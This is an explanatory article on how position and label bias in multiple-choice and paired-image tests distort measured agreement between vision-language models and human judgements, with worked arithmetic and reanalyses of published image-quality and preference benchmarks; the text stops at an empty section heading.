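# Label and position bias in multiple-choice tests of vision-language models, and its effect on measured agreement with humans

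## How a preference for one answer changes measured agreement

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes images and text as input and outputs text or a score for how well an image and a phrase match. Researchers often compare such models with people by giving both the same choices, such as which of two photographs looks better, which of two shapes suits an invented word, or which of two lines is longer. They then count how often the model picks what most people picked. A high count suggests that the model judges pictures somewhat as people do. But a model that nearly always picks the first option, or nearly always answers "A", can reach a high count without using the picture. The same habit can also lower the count for a model whose judgements do resemble people's.

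### The test and the two biases

The two-alternative forced-choice format comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. The respondent must pick one of two options and cannot answer "I don't know". In *Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system*, van der Reep, Molenaar and colleagues (2023) explain the arithmetic with a faint flash of light that appears at random in one of two intervals. An observer who detects the flash with probability P, and guesses otherwise, names the right interval with probability ½(1 + P). An observer who never detects the flash is therefore right 50% of the time, which is called the chance level.

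Questions about photographs or posters often have no physical fact to check an answer against, so evaluators use a human reference answer, meaning the answer most people gave or the option they rated higher. Raw agreement is the share of items on which the model gives that answer. With two options, 50% is the right baseline only if the model has no favourite answer or the test places the human answers evenly. Otherwise, a model can score above 50% without sharing people's judgement.

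A favourite answer can take two forms. Position bias is a tendency to choose the option in a particular place, such as the first, whatever it contains. Label bias is a tendency to choose a particular answer symbol or word, whatever it stands for. Take a photograph of a dog and the question "Which word describes this dog better?", with "calm" and "threatening" as the options. An evaluator can print the options in four ways:

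| Options as printed | Model that always takes the first option | Model that always takes "A" |
|---|---|---|
| (A) calm, (B) threatening | calm | calm |
| (A) threatening, (B) calm | threatening | threatening |
| (B) threatening, (A) calm | threatening | calm |
| (B) calm, (A) threatening | calm | threatening |

Many evaluations always print A first and swap only the words, which uses just the top two rows. In those rows, preferring the letter A and preferring the first position produce identical answers, so the evaluator can report only their combined effect, selection bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own check, which moved the correct answer through places A to D. Some models avoided D, but D was always last, so the check could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the position. *StylisticBias* (2026),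 a study of social judgements that VLMs make from photographs, used all four arrangements so that letter and position effects would average out. Printing the letters in reverse order, as in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), also separates letter from position. So does replacing the letters with meaningless codes. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a preference for the first image remained after that replacement.

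A model may also favour the word "calm", whatever the picture shows. This is also label bias, but it produces the same answer in all four rows, so the model looks consistent and reordering or relettering the options cannot reveal the bias. To detect it, the evaluator has to change the picture or the question.

People also show position bias. *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise* reports an experiment in which 17 listeners had to pick one of three sounds that were in fact identical. They chose the first 37.65% of the time, the second 33.75% and the third 28.60%. Human reference answers can have the same bias if every participant sees the options in the same order, so tests of people need the same precautions as tests of models.

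Not all models favour the first option. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked text models to pick out their own answer from a list. Llama 3 8B strongly preferred the first option and Claude Opus the last, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no preference between two options but leaned towards the end of the list when there were three or five. For simplicity, the examples below all use models that favour slot 1. The arithmetic is the same for a model that favours slot 2, with the slots swapped.

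### A habit that ignores the item

The simplest account treats the habit as a weighted coin toss. With probability b the model picks slot 1 regardless of content. Otherwise it judges the content, and picks the human reference answer with probability a. If the human answer sits in slot 1 on a share q of the items, then

raw agreement = bq + (1 − b)a.

This mixture model assumes that b is the same for every item, and that a does not depend on where the human answer sits.

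Suppose a model chooses its preferred position regardless of content on 80% of items (b = 0.8) and agrees with people only at chance on the rest (a = 0.5). On a test where the human answer is in that position 70% of the time (q = 0.7), the model scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. That 66% would look like real agreement with people. If the order of every item is reversed, q falls to 0.3 and the score falls to 34%, which would look like real disagreement. Neither score reflects how the model judges content. The gap between them is b(2q − 1), which is zero when q is exactly one half, whatever the value of b.

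*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when language models write multiple-choice questions, including questions about images, they place the correct answer unevenly, and that larger models do not reliably do better. A test built from such questions can favour a model that tends to choose the same positions in which the question-writing model places correct answers. Even when the order is randomised, positions can be uneven in the part of a test that people see. *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, randomised its display order, but the correct answer was still in second place in most of the items that human annotators saw. The paper therefore warns against interpreting the annotators' preference for second place as position bias.

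A preference for one answer can also understate agreement, even on a balanced test. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer regardless of content on 60% of items (b = 0.6) and agrees with people on 90% of the rest (a = 0.9). If the preferred answer matches the human answer on half the items (q = 0.5), raw agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. A model with no human-like judgement could get the same score on an unbalanced test.

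Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, illustrate this effect with text models. They had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. They measured preference for machine-written text, but the same arithmetic applies to agreement. If a model takes the first item 80% of the time and prefers machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, they write, the observed preference is only 58%, or 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 in the notation above.

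The 80% is b, the share of trials in which the model picks slot 1 regardless of content. In real data, the observed first-slot rate is higher than b, because judgements based on content also land in slot 1 about half the time on a balanced test. The observed rate is therefore b + (1 − b)/2, so a model with b = 0.8 would show a first-slot rate of 90%. The highest rate that Laurito and colleagues list for products is 73.18%, for Llama 3.1 70B, which corresponds to b of about 0.46. That bias would still reduce a 90% preference to a measured preference of about 71%.

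They asked about every pair in both orders, and noted that averaging the two might still hide part of the preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found 27 runs in their data that recorded how often the model had chosen the first text. Position decided from 8% to 84% of the items in these runs, with a median of 40%. Dropping those items changed the measured preference by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most. When Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with human ones, position decided 72% of the items, and the machine-written text won 63% of the trials. Since each position-decided item gives each side one win, the machine-written text must have won about 96% of the trials on the other 28%. On the items that content decided, Llama's preference for its own text was 1.9 points higher than the preference in the comparison cells, but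 its raw preference was 19.5 points lower, because position decided only 26% of the items in those cells. A reader who saw only the raw figures might have wrongly concluded that Llama was biased against its own writing.

### A bonus for the first slot

Modelling position bias as a coin toss that is independent of the item simplifies the arithmetic, but is probably wrong for most models. It implies that a model with a strong bias will choose a ruined photograph over a sharp one just as often as it overlooks a small difference between two good ones. A more plausible account adds a fixed bonus to the score of the option in slot 1, and the model then chooses the option with the highest score.

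Suppose the model gives the picture in slot 1 a bonus of 5 points on its internal scale, and one picture is 3 points better than the other. The better picture leads by 8 when it comes first and trails by 2 when it comes second. The model therefore picks slot 1 both times and agrees with the human answer in exactly one of the two orders, whichever picture the human chose. If the better picture is 9 points ahead, it leads by 14 in one order and by 4 in the other, so the model picks it both times. The bonus thus decides the answer on exactly those items where the difference between the pictures is smaller than the bonus.

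Two quantities describe the result. The flip rate is the share of items on which the chosen content changes when only the order changes. Conditional agreement is agreement with humans counted only on items with an order-consistent choice, meaning a choice of the same content in every order tested. Averaged over both orders,

raw agreement = ½ × flip rate + (1 − flip rate) × conditional agreement.

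With two options and one answer per order, this result follows from arithmetic, whatever causes the flips. The two accounts differ on what conditional agreement means. If the habit takes over at random, the order-consistent items are a random sample, and conditional agreement estimates a for the whole test. If the habit adds a bonus to the preferred answer's score, the order-consistent items are those on which the model's scores for the two options differ greatly. People will tend to find many of those items easy too, so conditional agreement gives little information about the close calls. On those, the model may lean slightly towards people's answer, slightly away from it, or neither way, and averaging over the two orders gives 50% in all three cases.

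Evidence from text models favours the bonus over the coin toss. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. They showed each pair in both orders and sorted the pairs by how far apart human raters had placed them. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice on 66% of pairs in the quarter with the narrowest gaps and 96% in the quarter with the widest. Gemma-3-12B went from 57% to 96%. Every model was more consistent on the wide pairs in both collections, which a coin toss with a fixed b would not produce. The fit is imperfect, since Gemma-3-4B kept its choice on only 46% of the widest readability pairs (9% of the closest). Either its bonus is very large or some gaps that people find wide are narrow for the model. Brocai and Becker lean towards the second explanation for the flips that every model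 still made on wide pairs. Although Gemma-3-4B changed its answer on 78% of all the readability pairs, its few stable choices carried enough information to produce a ranking of the texts that correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking.

In a less rigid version of the bonus, the judge's choice is partly random. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a judge that picks the option in slot 1 with probability σ(γx + β). Here x is how much better that option is than the other, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, β is the bonus, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Averaging over the two orders removes the preference for slot 1, so equally good options are each chosen exactly 50% of the time, but the averaged choices still respond less to real differences in quality. When the options are nearly equal, the slope of the averaged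 choices on the log-odds scale is γ(1 − D²), where D is the probability of choosing slot 1 minus that of choosing slot 2 when the options are equal. A judge that picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time has D = 0.8 and keeps 36% of its sensitivity.

The mixture model with b = 0.8 also has a D of 0.8, so the two accounts can be compared directly. The table shows how often a model would pick the human-preferred option, averaged over both orders, given how often it would pick that option with no habit.

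| With no habit | Coin-toss habit, b = 0.8 | Bonus with the same D |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 54% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% |
| 99% | 60% | 96% |

The two accounts give similar results for close calls but very different results for clear ones, because a large difference between the options can outweigh a bonus but has no effect on a coin toss. The 58% in the published illustration is therefore close to a worst case. A real model that chose the first slot at the same rate when the options were equal would probably show more of its preference on clear items, but still much less than all of it.

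The flattening can also change rankings. In data on 18 language-model judges, Liu and colleagues found that Llama-4-Scout's fitted sensitivity when they averaged over both orders was 54% of its value when they modelled position. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that judges use to compare chatbots, a fit without position ranked claude-v1 first. Adding position to the fit moved GPT-4 to first, which matched the human votes.

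### What the usual remedies change

Evaluators have a few standard responses to label and position bias. The two models from the earlier examples show most of the differences between these responses, and a third model with no such bias is included for comparison. The flip rates assume that a model judges an item's content the same way when the order changes.

| | b = 0.8, a = 0.5 | b = 0.6, a = 0.9 | b = 0, a = 0.9 |
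|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, q = 0.7 | 66% | 78% | 90% |
| Raw agreement, q = 0.5 | 50% | 66% | 90% |
| Agreement when the human answer is in slot 1 | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Agreement when the human answer is in slot 2 | 10% | 36% | 90% |
| Flip rate | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Conditional agreement | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa, q = 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Tossing a coin to order the options for each item makes q, the share of items where the human answer comes first, equal to one half on average, but q can differ from one half on any single test. The standard deviation of q over n items is √(0.25/n), which is about 8 percentage points for 40 items. A model that always answers "first" would then score between roughly 34% and 66% in 19 tests out of 20. With 400 items, the standard deviation is 2.5 points and the problem mostly disappears. Tests of VLMs against human perception can be small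 because every item needs human answers, and a single random order gives small tests only weak protection against position bias.

Counterbalancing means presenting the items so that each option appears equally often in each position. The simplest version puts the human answer in slot 1 on exactly half the items, which fixes q at 0.5, so the always-first model scores exactly 50%. Chance can still affect the score if the habit works like a bonus, because the close calls may not be balanced even when the whole test is. For example, if 20 of the 40 items are close calls and the human answer is in slot 1 on 13 of them, that imbalance alone adds 7.5 points to the score.

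Asking about every item in both orders removes that luck and shows which items flip, but it takes twice as many queries. With graded answers, it also lets the evaluator separate a preference for content from a preference for a slot. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) does this for language models comparing a candidate text with a fixed reference. Verdicts run from +2 (the text in slot A is much better) to −2. A preference for the candidate changes sign when the candidate moves to slot B, while a preference for a slot does not. Half the difference between the two verdicts therefore measures the content preference, and half their sum measures the slot preference. For the judge DeepSeek these were −0.52 and −0.33, so its verdicts favoured the reference text, as expected, and also slot B. The paper notes that the method can mislead near the ends of the scale, where a verdict can't go any higher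 or lower.

These three steps change q, but none of them restores hidden agreement. With q at one half, raw agreement becomes b/2 + (1 − b)a, and the model in the middle column stays at 66% however many times the evaluator shuffles. Shuffling removes the extra agreement a model gains when its habit matches the answer key. It doesn't recover the content judgement on items where the habit overrode it, and those items now contribute 50% each. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a panel of text models that changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Balancing the orders cancels pure slot-following, but it also cancels any real preference on the pairs that flipped. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that choose one of five scores from a printed list. Balancing the order of the list corrected for the bias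 mechanically, but it brought the scores closer to human ones only for judges that already had a strong bias.

An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that option order does not affect a model. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test of image understanding, shuffled its answer options and found that accuracy changed by only 0.33% and the ranking of models stayed the same. This supports the paper's conclusion that option order did not create the gaps between models. It does not show that models kept the same individual answers, because even a strong preference for one label or position barely changes the average if the original key was close to balanced. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of VLMs as judges, uses a measure of position bias with the same limitation. It subtracts overall accuracy in the reversed order from overall accuracy in the original order. For a two-option test, this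 difference is b(2q − 1), which is zero for any b when the key is balanced.

**Accuracy by slot.** Calculating agreement separately for each slot that held the human answer avoids this problem and needs only one order per item. In the mixture model, agreement is b + (1 − b)a when the human answer is in slot 1 and (1 − b)a when it is in slot 2. The difference is b, and dividing the slot 2 figure by 1 − b gives a. In the middle column of the table, b is 96% − 36% = 60% and a is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9, so an evaluator could recover the hidden 90% from a test that asked each question once. The recovery would be rough on 40 items, where the estimate of b would have a standard error of about 12 points. If the habit is really a bonus, the same calculation gives the flip rate and the conditional agreement, subject to the caveat about easy items. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which tests models that compare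 audio clips, reports accuracy by slot, the share of pairs that a model answers the same way in both orders, and the share that it answers both consistently and correctly. One of the models tested, SpeechJudge, showed an average gap of 29.4 points in favour of the second slot.

**Keeping only consistent choices.** Some evaluators ask each question twice and discard the items on which the model's answer changes. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in which a text and an image pointed to different answers. The study swapped the answer labels and kept the 75–80% of pairs on which the model gave the same answer both times. *TASTE* (2026), a comparison of VLMs with graphic designers, reports both kinds of figure for each model. Discarding the changed answers recovers the 90% in the middle column,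 but it changes which items, and possibly which models, the result describes. When Awuni and colleagues restricted their analysis to consistent pairs, the extra support that judges gave to models of their own family rose from 6.7 to 21.1 percentage points. They declined to call the larger figure a correction because the consistent pairs were a selected subset, with many more items from the judge Qwen than from the judge Gemma.

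**Cohen's kappa.** This statistic compares observed agreement with the agreement that two respondents would reach if each kept its own answer rates but answered independently of the other. *Pothen* (2026), a test of whether VLMs can tell where a cultural object comes from, gives the usual formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Consider a model that always answers "first". If the human answer is first on a share q of items, observed agreement is q, expected agreement is also q, and κ is zero for any q below 1. The statistic handles the milder case as well. The model with b = 0.8 and a = 0.5 chooses slot 1 on 90% of items, so on the lopsided test its expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. That is exactly what it scored, and κ is again zero. For this to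 work, the evaluator must compute κ on the slots or letters that the model and the people chose, since those are what the habit acts on.

The correction can be large. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 language-model judges, the best judge on MT-Bench matched the reference labels 84.9% of the time but had a κ of only 0.511, which implies an expected agreement of about 69%. *Pothen* reports 89.46% agreement between human and model labels with a κ of 0.787, which implies expected agreement near 50%. The two results differ by less than five percentage points in raw agreement but by almost 0.28 in κ. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that when labels are skewed, κ can be close to zero even if raw agreement is high. Like shuffling, however, κ does not show whether a low score comes from a habit or from poor judgement. The model that agrees with people on 90% of the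 items it judges by content gets a κ of 0.32, where it would get 0.80 without the habit.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone tested language models, and signal detection theory is their main tool for it. The theory describes an observer who receives some noisy quantity of evidence and answers "yes" when it passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the evidence lies on trials with and without a signal, in units of the noise. The criterion, c, is where the observer puts the threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates from the hit rate H (how often the observer says yes when there is a signal) and the false-alarm rate FA (how often when there is none):

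d′ = z(H) − z(FA), c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0.

Signal detection theory can be applied to a forced choice by treating the model's answer "slot 1" as "yes" and a human answer in slot 1 as the signal. The model with b = 0.8 and a = 0.5 then has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.9. Its sensitivity is correctly measured as zero, and its criterion is −1.28, a strong bias toward answering "slot 1". The model with b = 0.6 and a = 0.9 has rates of 0.96 and 0.64, which give d′ = 1.39 and c = −1.05. Without the habit, its d′ would be 2.56. The theory detects this model's sensitivity but understates it, because it treats the habit as a shifted threshold, equivalent to a bonus for slot 1, whereas the model answers "slot 1" by habit on a random 60% of questions. Whether d′ can recover hidden agreement depends on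 which account better describes a model's habit.

Researchers have studied this question in people, but it is more open for models. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that observers guess when they are within a zone of uncertainty, and that their guesses are biased. Pooling the two orders then mixes perception with guessing, and no later analysis can separate them. They recommend letting observers report that they are undecided. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted both the indecision model and signal detection to human choices between clockwise and anticlockwise, and signal detection described the data better in nearly every case.

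Forced choice gives some protection against response bias because the observer has to compare the alternatives. In a yes/no task, as van der Reep and colleagues point out, the observer can set the threshold anywhere. For the same reason, *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* assigns position bias to forced choices and criterion bias to tasks with one stimulus at a time. The protection depends on the observer having no preferred position. According to *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, an observer with d′ = 1 and a neutral criterion is right about 76% of the time in each interval. If the same observer prefers one interval, accuracy in that interval rises even though the observer can perceive no more than before.

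The distinction matters most when the answers are words. Dong and colleagues examined language models that must decide whether an action is warranted. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely acted even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini acted on most items, including many where it should not have. On a yes/no test that Dong and colleagues made themselves, most models seemed reluctant to say that an action was warranted. To check whether this was reluctance to act or a preference for the word "No", they also asked each question in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant "act". Reversing the question does not change a real reluctance to act, but it flips the sign of a preference for "No". Half the sum of the two criteria therefore measures the reluctance, and half their difference measures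 the preference, as with two answer orders. Twelve of the 16 models tested were still reluctant to act after this correction. In the other four, GLM-4-32B and three versions of Qwen3.5, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for "No".

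## Choosing the better of two images: quality and preference tests

Image-quality researchers have long asked people to rate photographs damaged to different degrees by blur, noise or compression. An image's average rating is its mean opinion score. These ratings make forced-choice tests of VLMs easy to build, because any two rated images form an item. The model must pick the image that looks better, and the one with the higher mean opinion score is the human reference answer.

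### Five models in 2024

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *2AFC Prompting of Large Multimodal Models for Image Quality Assessment*. They drew 1,060 images from eight quality datasets and tested four open models (IDEFICS-Instruct, mPLUG-Owl, XComposer-VL and Q-Instruct) and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Two of the datasets had no mean opinion scores, so 20 people rated 200 of their images for the study. These new ratings also guarded against the possibility that GPT-4V had seen the published ones in training. Newer systems have since replaced all five models, but the test is still useful because it reports order effects and agreement separately.

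Each model saw two images, introduced as "the first image" and "the second image", and had to say which had better visual quality. It then saw the same pair in the opposite order. Because the label "first" always went with the first position, the test measures selection bias but can't separate label bias from position bias.

Zhu and colleagues define three measures. Consistency (written κ, but unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the share of pairs on which the model picks the same image in both orders, or one minus the flip rate. Accuracy, according to the printed formula, is the share of those consistent pairs on which the model picks the image with the higher mean opinion score, which would make it the same as conditional agreement. Correlation compares people's scores with a ranking of all the images that the evaluators build from the model's pairwise choices.

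To build the ranking, they give each image i a quality score qᵢ and assume that the model prefers image i to image j with probability Φ(qᵢ − qⱼ). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability is one half for equal scores and approaches 1 as image i pulls ahead. If Cᵢⱼ counts how often the model preferred i to j, the chosen scores are those that maximise

Σ Cᵢⱼ log Φ(qᵢ − qⱼ) − ½ Σ qᵢ²,

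subject to the scores adding up to zero. The first sum favours scores that make the observed choices likely. The second pulls every score towards zero, so that an image that won all its comparisons does not run off to infinity. Pairs on which the model changed its answer do not enter the counts at all, and an image whose pairs all flipped stays at zero, in the middle of the ranking. Finally, the evaluators fit a monotonic curve (one that only rises or only falls) from the model's scores to the human ones and compute an ordinary linear correlation. As a check on the method, they let the mean opinion scores themselves act as the judge, and the ranking settled close to its best possible value within 12 rounds of random pairing.

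The table gives the results, weighted by the number of images, on the six datasets that already had human ratings. The fourth column is the published accuracy divided by the consistency, a calculation that is not in the paper.

| Model | Consistency | Published accuracy | Accuracy ÷ consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-Instruct | 0.286 | 0.137 | 0.48 | 0.470 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.377 | 0.189 | 0.50 | 0.396 |
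| XComposer-VL | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.50 | 0.463 |
| Q-Instruct | 0.432 | 0.292 | 0.68 | 0.449 |
| GPT-4V | 0.823 | 0.646 | 0.78 | 0.721 |

Three models of the same generation favoured different positions. IDEFICS-Instruct and mPLUG-Owl picked the second image more than 70% of the time, while XComposer-VL picked the first about 80% of the time. GPT-4V picked the same image in 82% of pairs when the order was reversed.

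### What the accuracy column measures

The published accuracy column, which lists 0.137 for IDEFICS-Instruct, may report the share of all pairs on which the model was both consistent and right. This is a simpler explanation than the literal reading, which would mean that when the model stuck to a choice, it chose the image that people thought worse 86% of the time. That would be remarkable, because a model has to perceive quality quite well to pick the worse image so reliably.

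Accuracy appears to be the share of all pairs on which a model chose both consistently and correctly, not the share of its consistent choices that were correct. The paper does not state this, but its results suggest it. Accuracy never exceeds consistency in the published results. In a second, harder test on finely graded differences, the two figures are identical to three decimals in eight non-zero cases. A joint rate would produce these matches if every consistent choice were correct, and they would be a strange coincidence otherwise. Where consistency is zero, accuracy is also reported as 0.000, although a share of no pairs is undefined. In the harder test, the figures for one of the datasets, CSIQ, also match whole numbers of pairs out of 96. XComposer-VL's consistency of 0.354 on noisy images is 34 pairs out of 96 and its accuracy of 0.302 is 29 out of 96, whereas no whole number out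 of 34 gives 0.302.

If this inference is correct, the fourth column of the table is the conditional agreement. GPT-4V then looks better, since it matched people on 78% of its consistent pairs rather than 65%. Q-Instruct shows some real agreement with people despite a strong order effect. The other three models matched people on about half of their consistent pairs, as expected by chance.

For those three models, even the consistent choices may be due to chance. A model that ignored the pictures and said "second" at random 75% of the time would pick the same image in both orders on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of pairs, and half of those picks would match the human answer. mPLUG-Owl's figures are 37.7% and 50%. When a model's answers vary from one query to the next, picking the same image in both orders is weak evidence that it judged the images' content. A low consistency rate is a reason to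 suspect that many of the consistent choices are luck.

XComposer-VL averaged 50% for a different reason. Its low scores on two image sets offset its higher scores on the other four. It picked the better image in only 39% of consistent pairs on the photographs of KonIQ-10k and SPAQ, two of the three largest sets, and in between 52% and 69% on the others.

### Positive correlations without agreement

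All three chance-level models nevertheless have correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 with human scores. IDEFICS-Instruct's correlation is slightly higher than Q-Instruct's (0.470 against 0.449), although Q-Instruct agreed with people far more often on the pairs it answered consistently. From the correlations alone, a reader would conclude that all four open models judge image quality moderately well.

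The curve fitted before the correlation is calculated is probably part of the reason. If the curve can fall as well as rise, the fit reverses a ranking that runs opposite to the human one, and the correlation comes out positive. On KonIQ-10k, XComposer-VL chose correctly 39% of the time, but its correlation was 0.463. On blurred images from CSIQ, its consistent choices were right about 30% of the time, and the correlation was 0.512. None of the published correlations is negative, although scores unrelated to quality should produce negative values about half the time. A flexible curve can also fit chance patterns, particularly in a set of only 30 images.

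The curve may not explain everything. Accidental patterns shrink as the number of images grows, yet IDEFICS-Instruct reached a correlation of 0.474 on 160 SPAQ images with a conditional agreement of about 45%. Linear correlation gives extra weight to the best and worst images, while accuracy counts every pair equally, so a model that recognised those images but misjudged the rest could have a high correlation and chance-level accuracy. The published figures do not show which explanation is right. Either way, the correlations are poor evidence that these three models agreed with people.

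*DynT2I-Eval* (2026), a framework for ranking image generators, also shows each pair in both orders, but when the two verdicts contradict each other, it records a tie instead of dropping the pair. If the model flips because it finds the two images nearly equal, a tie keeps that information. But a tie is misleading when the flip comes from a habit unrelated to the images, because the model never judged them equal.

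### Close calls and a human for comparison

The harder test gives some evidence about which kind of flip GPT-4V produced. Zhu and colleagues paired CSIQ images of the same scene with the same type of damage at different strengths, and had one person do the same task as the models. The person was consistent on 91% of pairs and GPT-4V on 42%. Dividing accuracy by consistency shows that GPT-4V was right on 96% of its consistent pairs and the person on 98%. GPT-4V could evidently tell which image was better in many pairs, and its raw agreement over both orders, about 69%, understates how reliable its consistent judgements were.

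In another set, the two images had the same strength of damage but different types, such as blur against compression. When the images were swapped, GPT-4V kept its choice on 1% of pairs at the mildest of five damage levels, then on 6%, 34%, 60% and 60% as the damage grew. The person's consistency also rose, from 41% to 96%. The slot-bonus account in the previous section predicts such a rise, but it doesn't fit the result at the highest level, where GPT-4V's consistent choices matched the human scores only 52% of the time. GPT-4V apparently ranked types of severe damage consistently, but often differently from people.

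Ranking the models by consistency alone would have given the wrong order. Averaged over the five levels, mPLUG-Owl was more consistent than GPT-4V (46% against 33%), and the paper takes mPLUG-Owl's scores as a sign that it distinguishes fine differences better than the other open models. But its consistent choices were right about 53% of the time, against 75% for GPT-4V.

The test also included smartphone photographs of similar quality. The person was consistent on 86% of these pairs but matched the mean opinion score on only 63% of them. GPT-4V's figure was 61%. One observer is too few for a firm benchmark, but the comparison suggests that a conditional agreement of about 60% may be near what an individual human achieves on such pairs.

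### When the human answer always comes first

Much stronger models still show large order effects in preference tests. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026), a paper on using VLMs to judge generated images, tested three VLMs on HPDv3, a large collection of human choices between two images that usually come from the same text prompt. It ran the test set once in its original order and once with the images in every pair swapped.

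Each model judged the pairs under three conditions. In the first, it had no special guidance. In the second, it received a rubric, a written list of criteria (such as whether the requested objects are present) that a VLM had generated from examples of human preferences. In the third, the instructions for writing the rubric also included a fixed set of human-selected examples with reasons for each preference. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the model chose the image people preferred.

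| Evaluator | Original order | Reversed order | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5 | 49.9 | 34.6 | 67.2 |
| with rubric | 86.0 | 54.4 | 31.6 | 70.2 |
| with rubric and human examples | 90.1 | 79.8 | 10.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7 | 56.1 | 32.6 | 72.4 |
| with rubric | 90.2 | 62.0 | 28.2 | 76.1 |
| with rubric and human examples | 93.4 | 84.1 | 9.3 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 61.5 | 30.2 | 76.6 |
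| with rubric | 92.2 | 64.4 | 27.8 | 78.3 |
| with rubric and human examples | 95.2 | 86.3 | 8.9 | 90.8 |

The way the dataset stores its pairs can explain the large differences. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), who produced HPDv3 as part of *HPSv3*, write in their documentation that the preferred image always comes first, including in the test set. If *Auto-Rubric as Reward* kept that order, the human-preferred image was in slot 1 for every item in the original run and in slot 2 for every item in the reversed run. The results support this. If the preferred images were split evenly between the slots, swapping every pair would barely change accuracy, so a 30-point difference requires a very uneven split.

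False agreement produces a high score when the image people preferred is in the model's favoured slot and a much lower score when it is in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to agree with people on 92% of pairs in the original order, but its average over both orders is 77%, so the slot added 15 points. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports the two-order averages as its headline accuracies, which excludes this inflation. An evaluator who ran the file only once, in its stored order, would have reported 92%.

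Testing only the stored order would also have made Gemini seem almost 15 points better than HPSv3, the scoring model that Ma and colleagues trained on this kind of data. HPSv3 scores each image separately and compares the scores, so neither image occupies an answer slot. It matches the human choice on 76.9% of HPDv3 pairs, almost the same as Gemini's average over both orders.

Even when accuracy falls steeply in the reversed order, some of the agreement may still be real. If a model chose by slot alone, its accuracies in the two orders would add up to 100%, so 85% in one would mean 15% in the other. The three unguided models have totals of 134%, 145% and 153%, so they did not choose by slot alone. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* calls Qwen3-VL-8B's 49.9% in the reversed order "near-random", but it is better than that. Qwen chose the first slot on 67% of trials overall, and a model that did so regardless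 of quality would have scored only 33% in the reversed order.

The two accuracies also set a lower limit on conditional agreement. If every flip went towards the first slot, the flip rate equals the difference in accuracy between the two orders, and conditional agreement is 88% for Gemini (61.5/69.8), 83% for GPT-5 and 76% for Qwen. If some pairs flipped towards the second slot, the true flip rate and conditional agreement are both higher, but only the answers to individual pairs would show by how much. These figures cover only consistent pairs, which are probably the easier part of the test.

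In signal detection terms, with "slot 1" as the "yes" answer, the sensitivity d′ of the unguided models is 1.01 for Qwen, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.68 for Gemini, while their criteria are nearly identical at −0.51, −0.53 and −0.55. The stronger models were thus better at identifying the image people preferred, but were just as biased towards the first slot. Their results differed less between orders because their greater sensitivity more often outweighed that bias. This agrees with the paper's view that the bias does not disappear as models become more capable.

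By the same calculation, rubrics without human examples raised sensitivity but left the criterion almost unchanged (−0.48, −0.49 and −0.52). Rubrics with human examples moved the criterion about halfway to zero and raised sensitivity to between 2.1 and 2.8. The examples came from the training part of the same benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect these particular annotators' preferences. The examples also listed the preferred image first, which one might have expected to strengthen the lean towards slot 1.

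An evaluator can test for position bias by deliberately putting the better image in the same position every time. *EditReward* (2025) did this with pairs of edited images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.28% when the better image was always on the left and 50.16% when it was always on the right. Its preference for the left was small, at about 5 points, but its average was only 52.7%, so a small difference between the orders does not guarantee good agreement with humans.

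### Repeated questions in a fixed order

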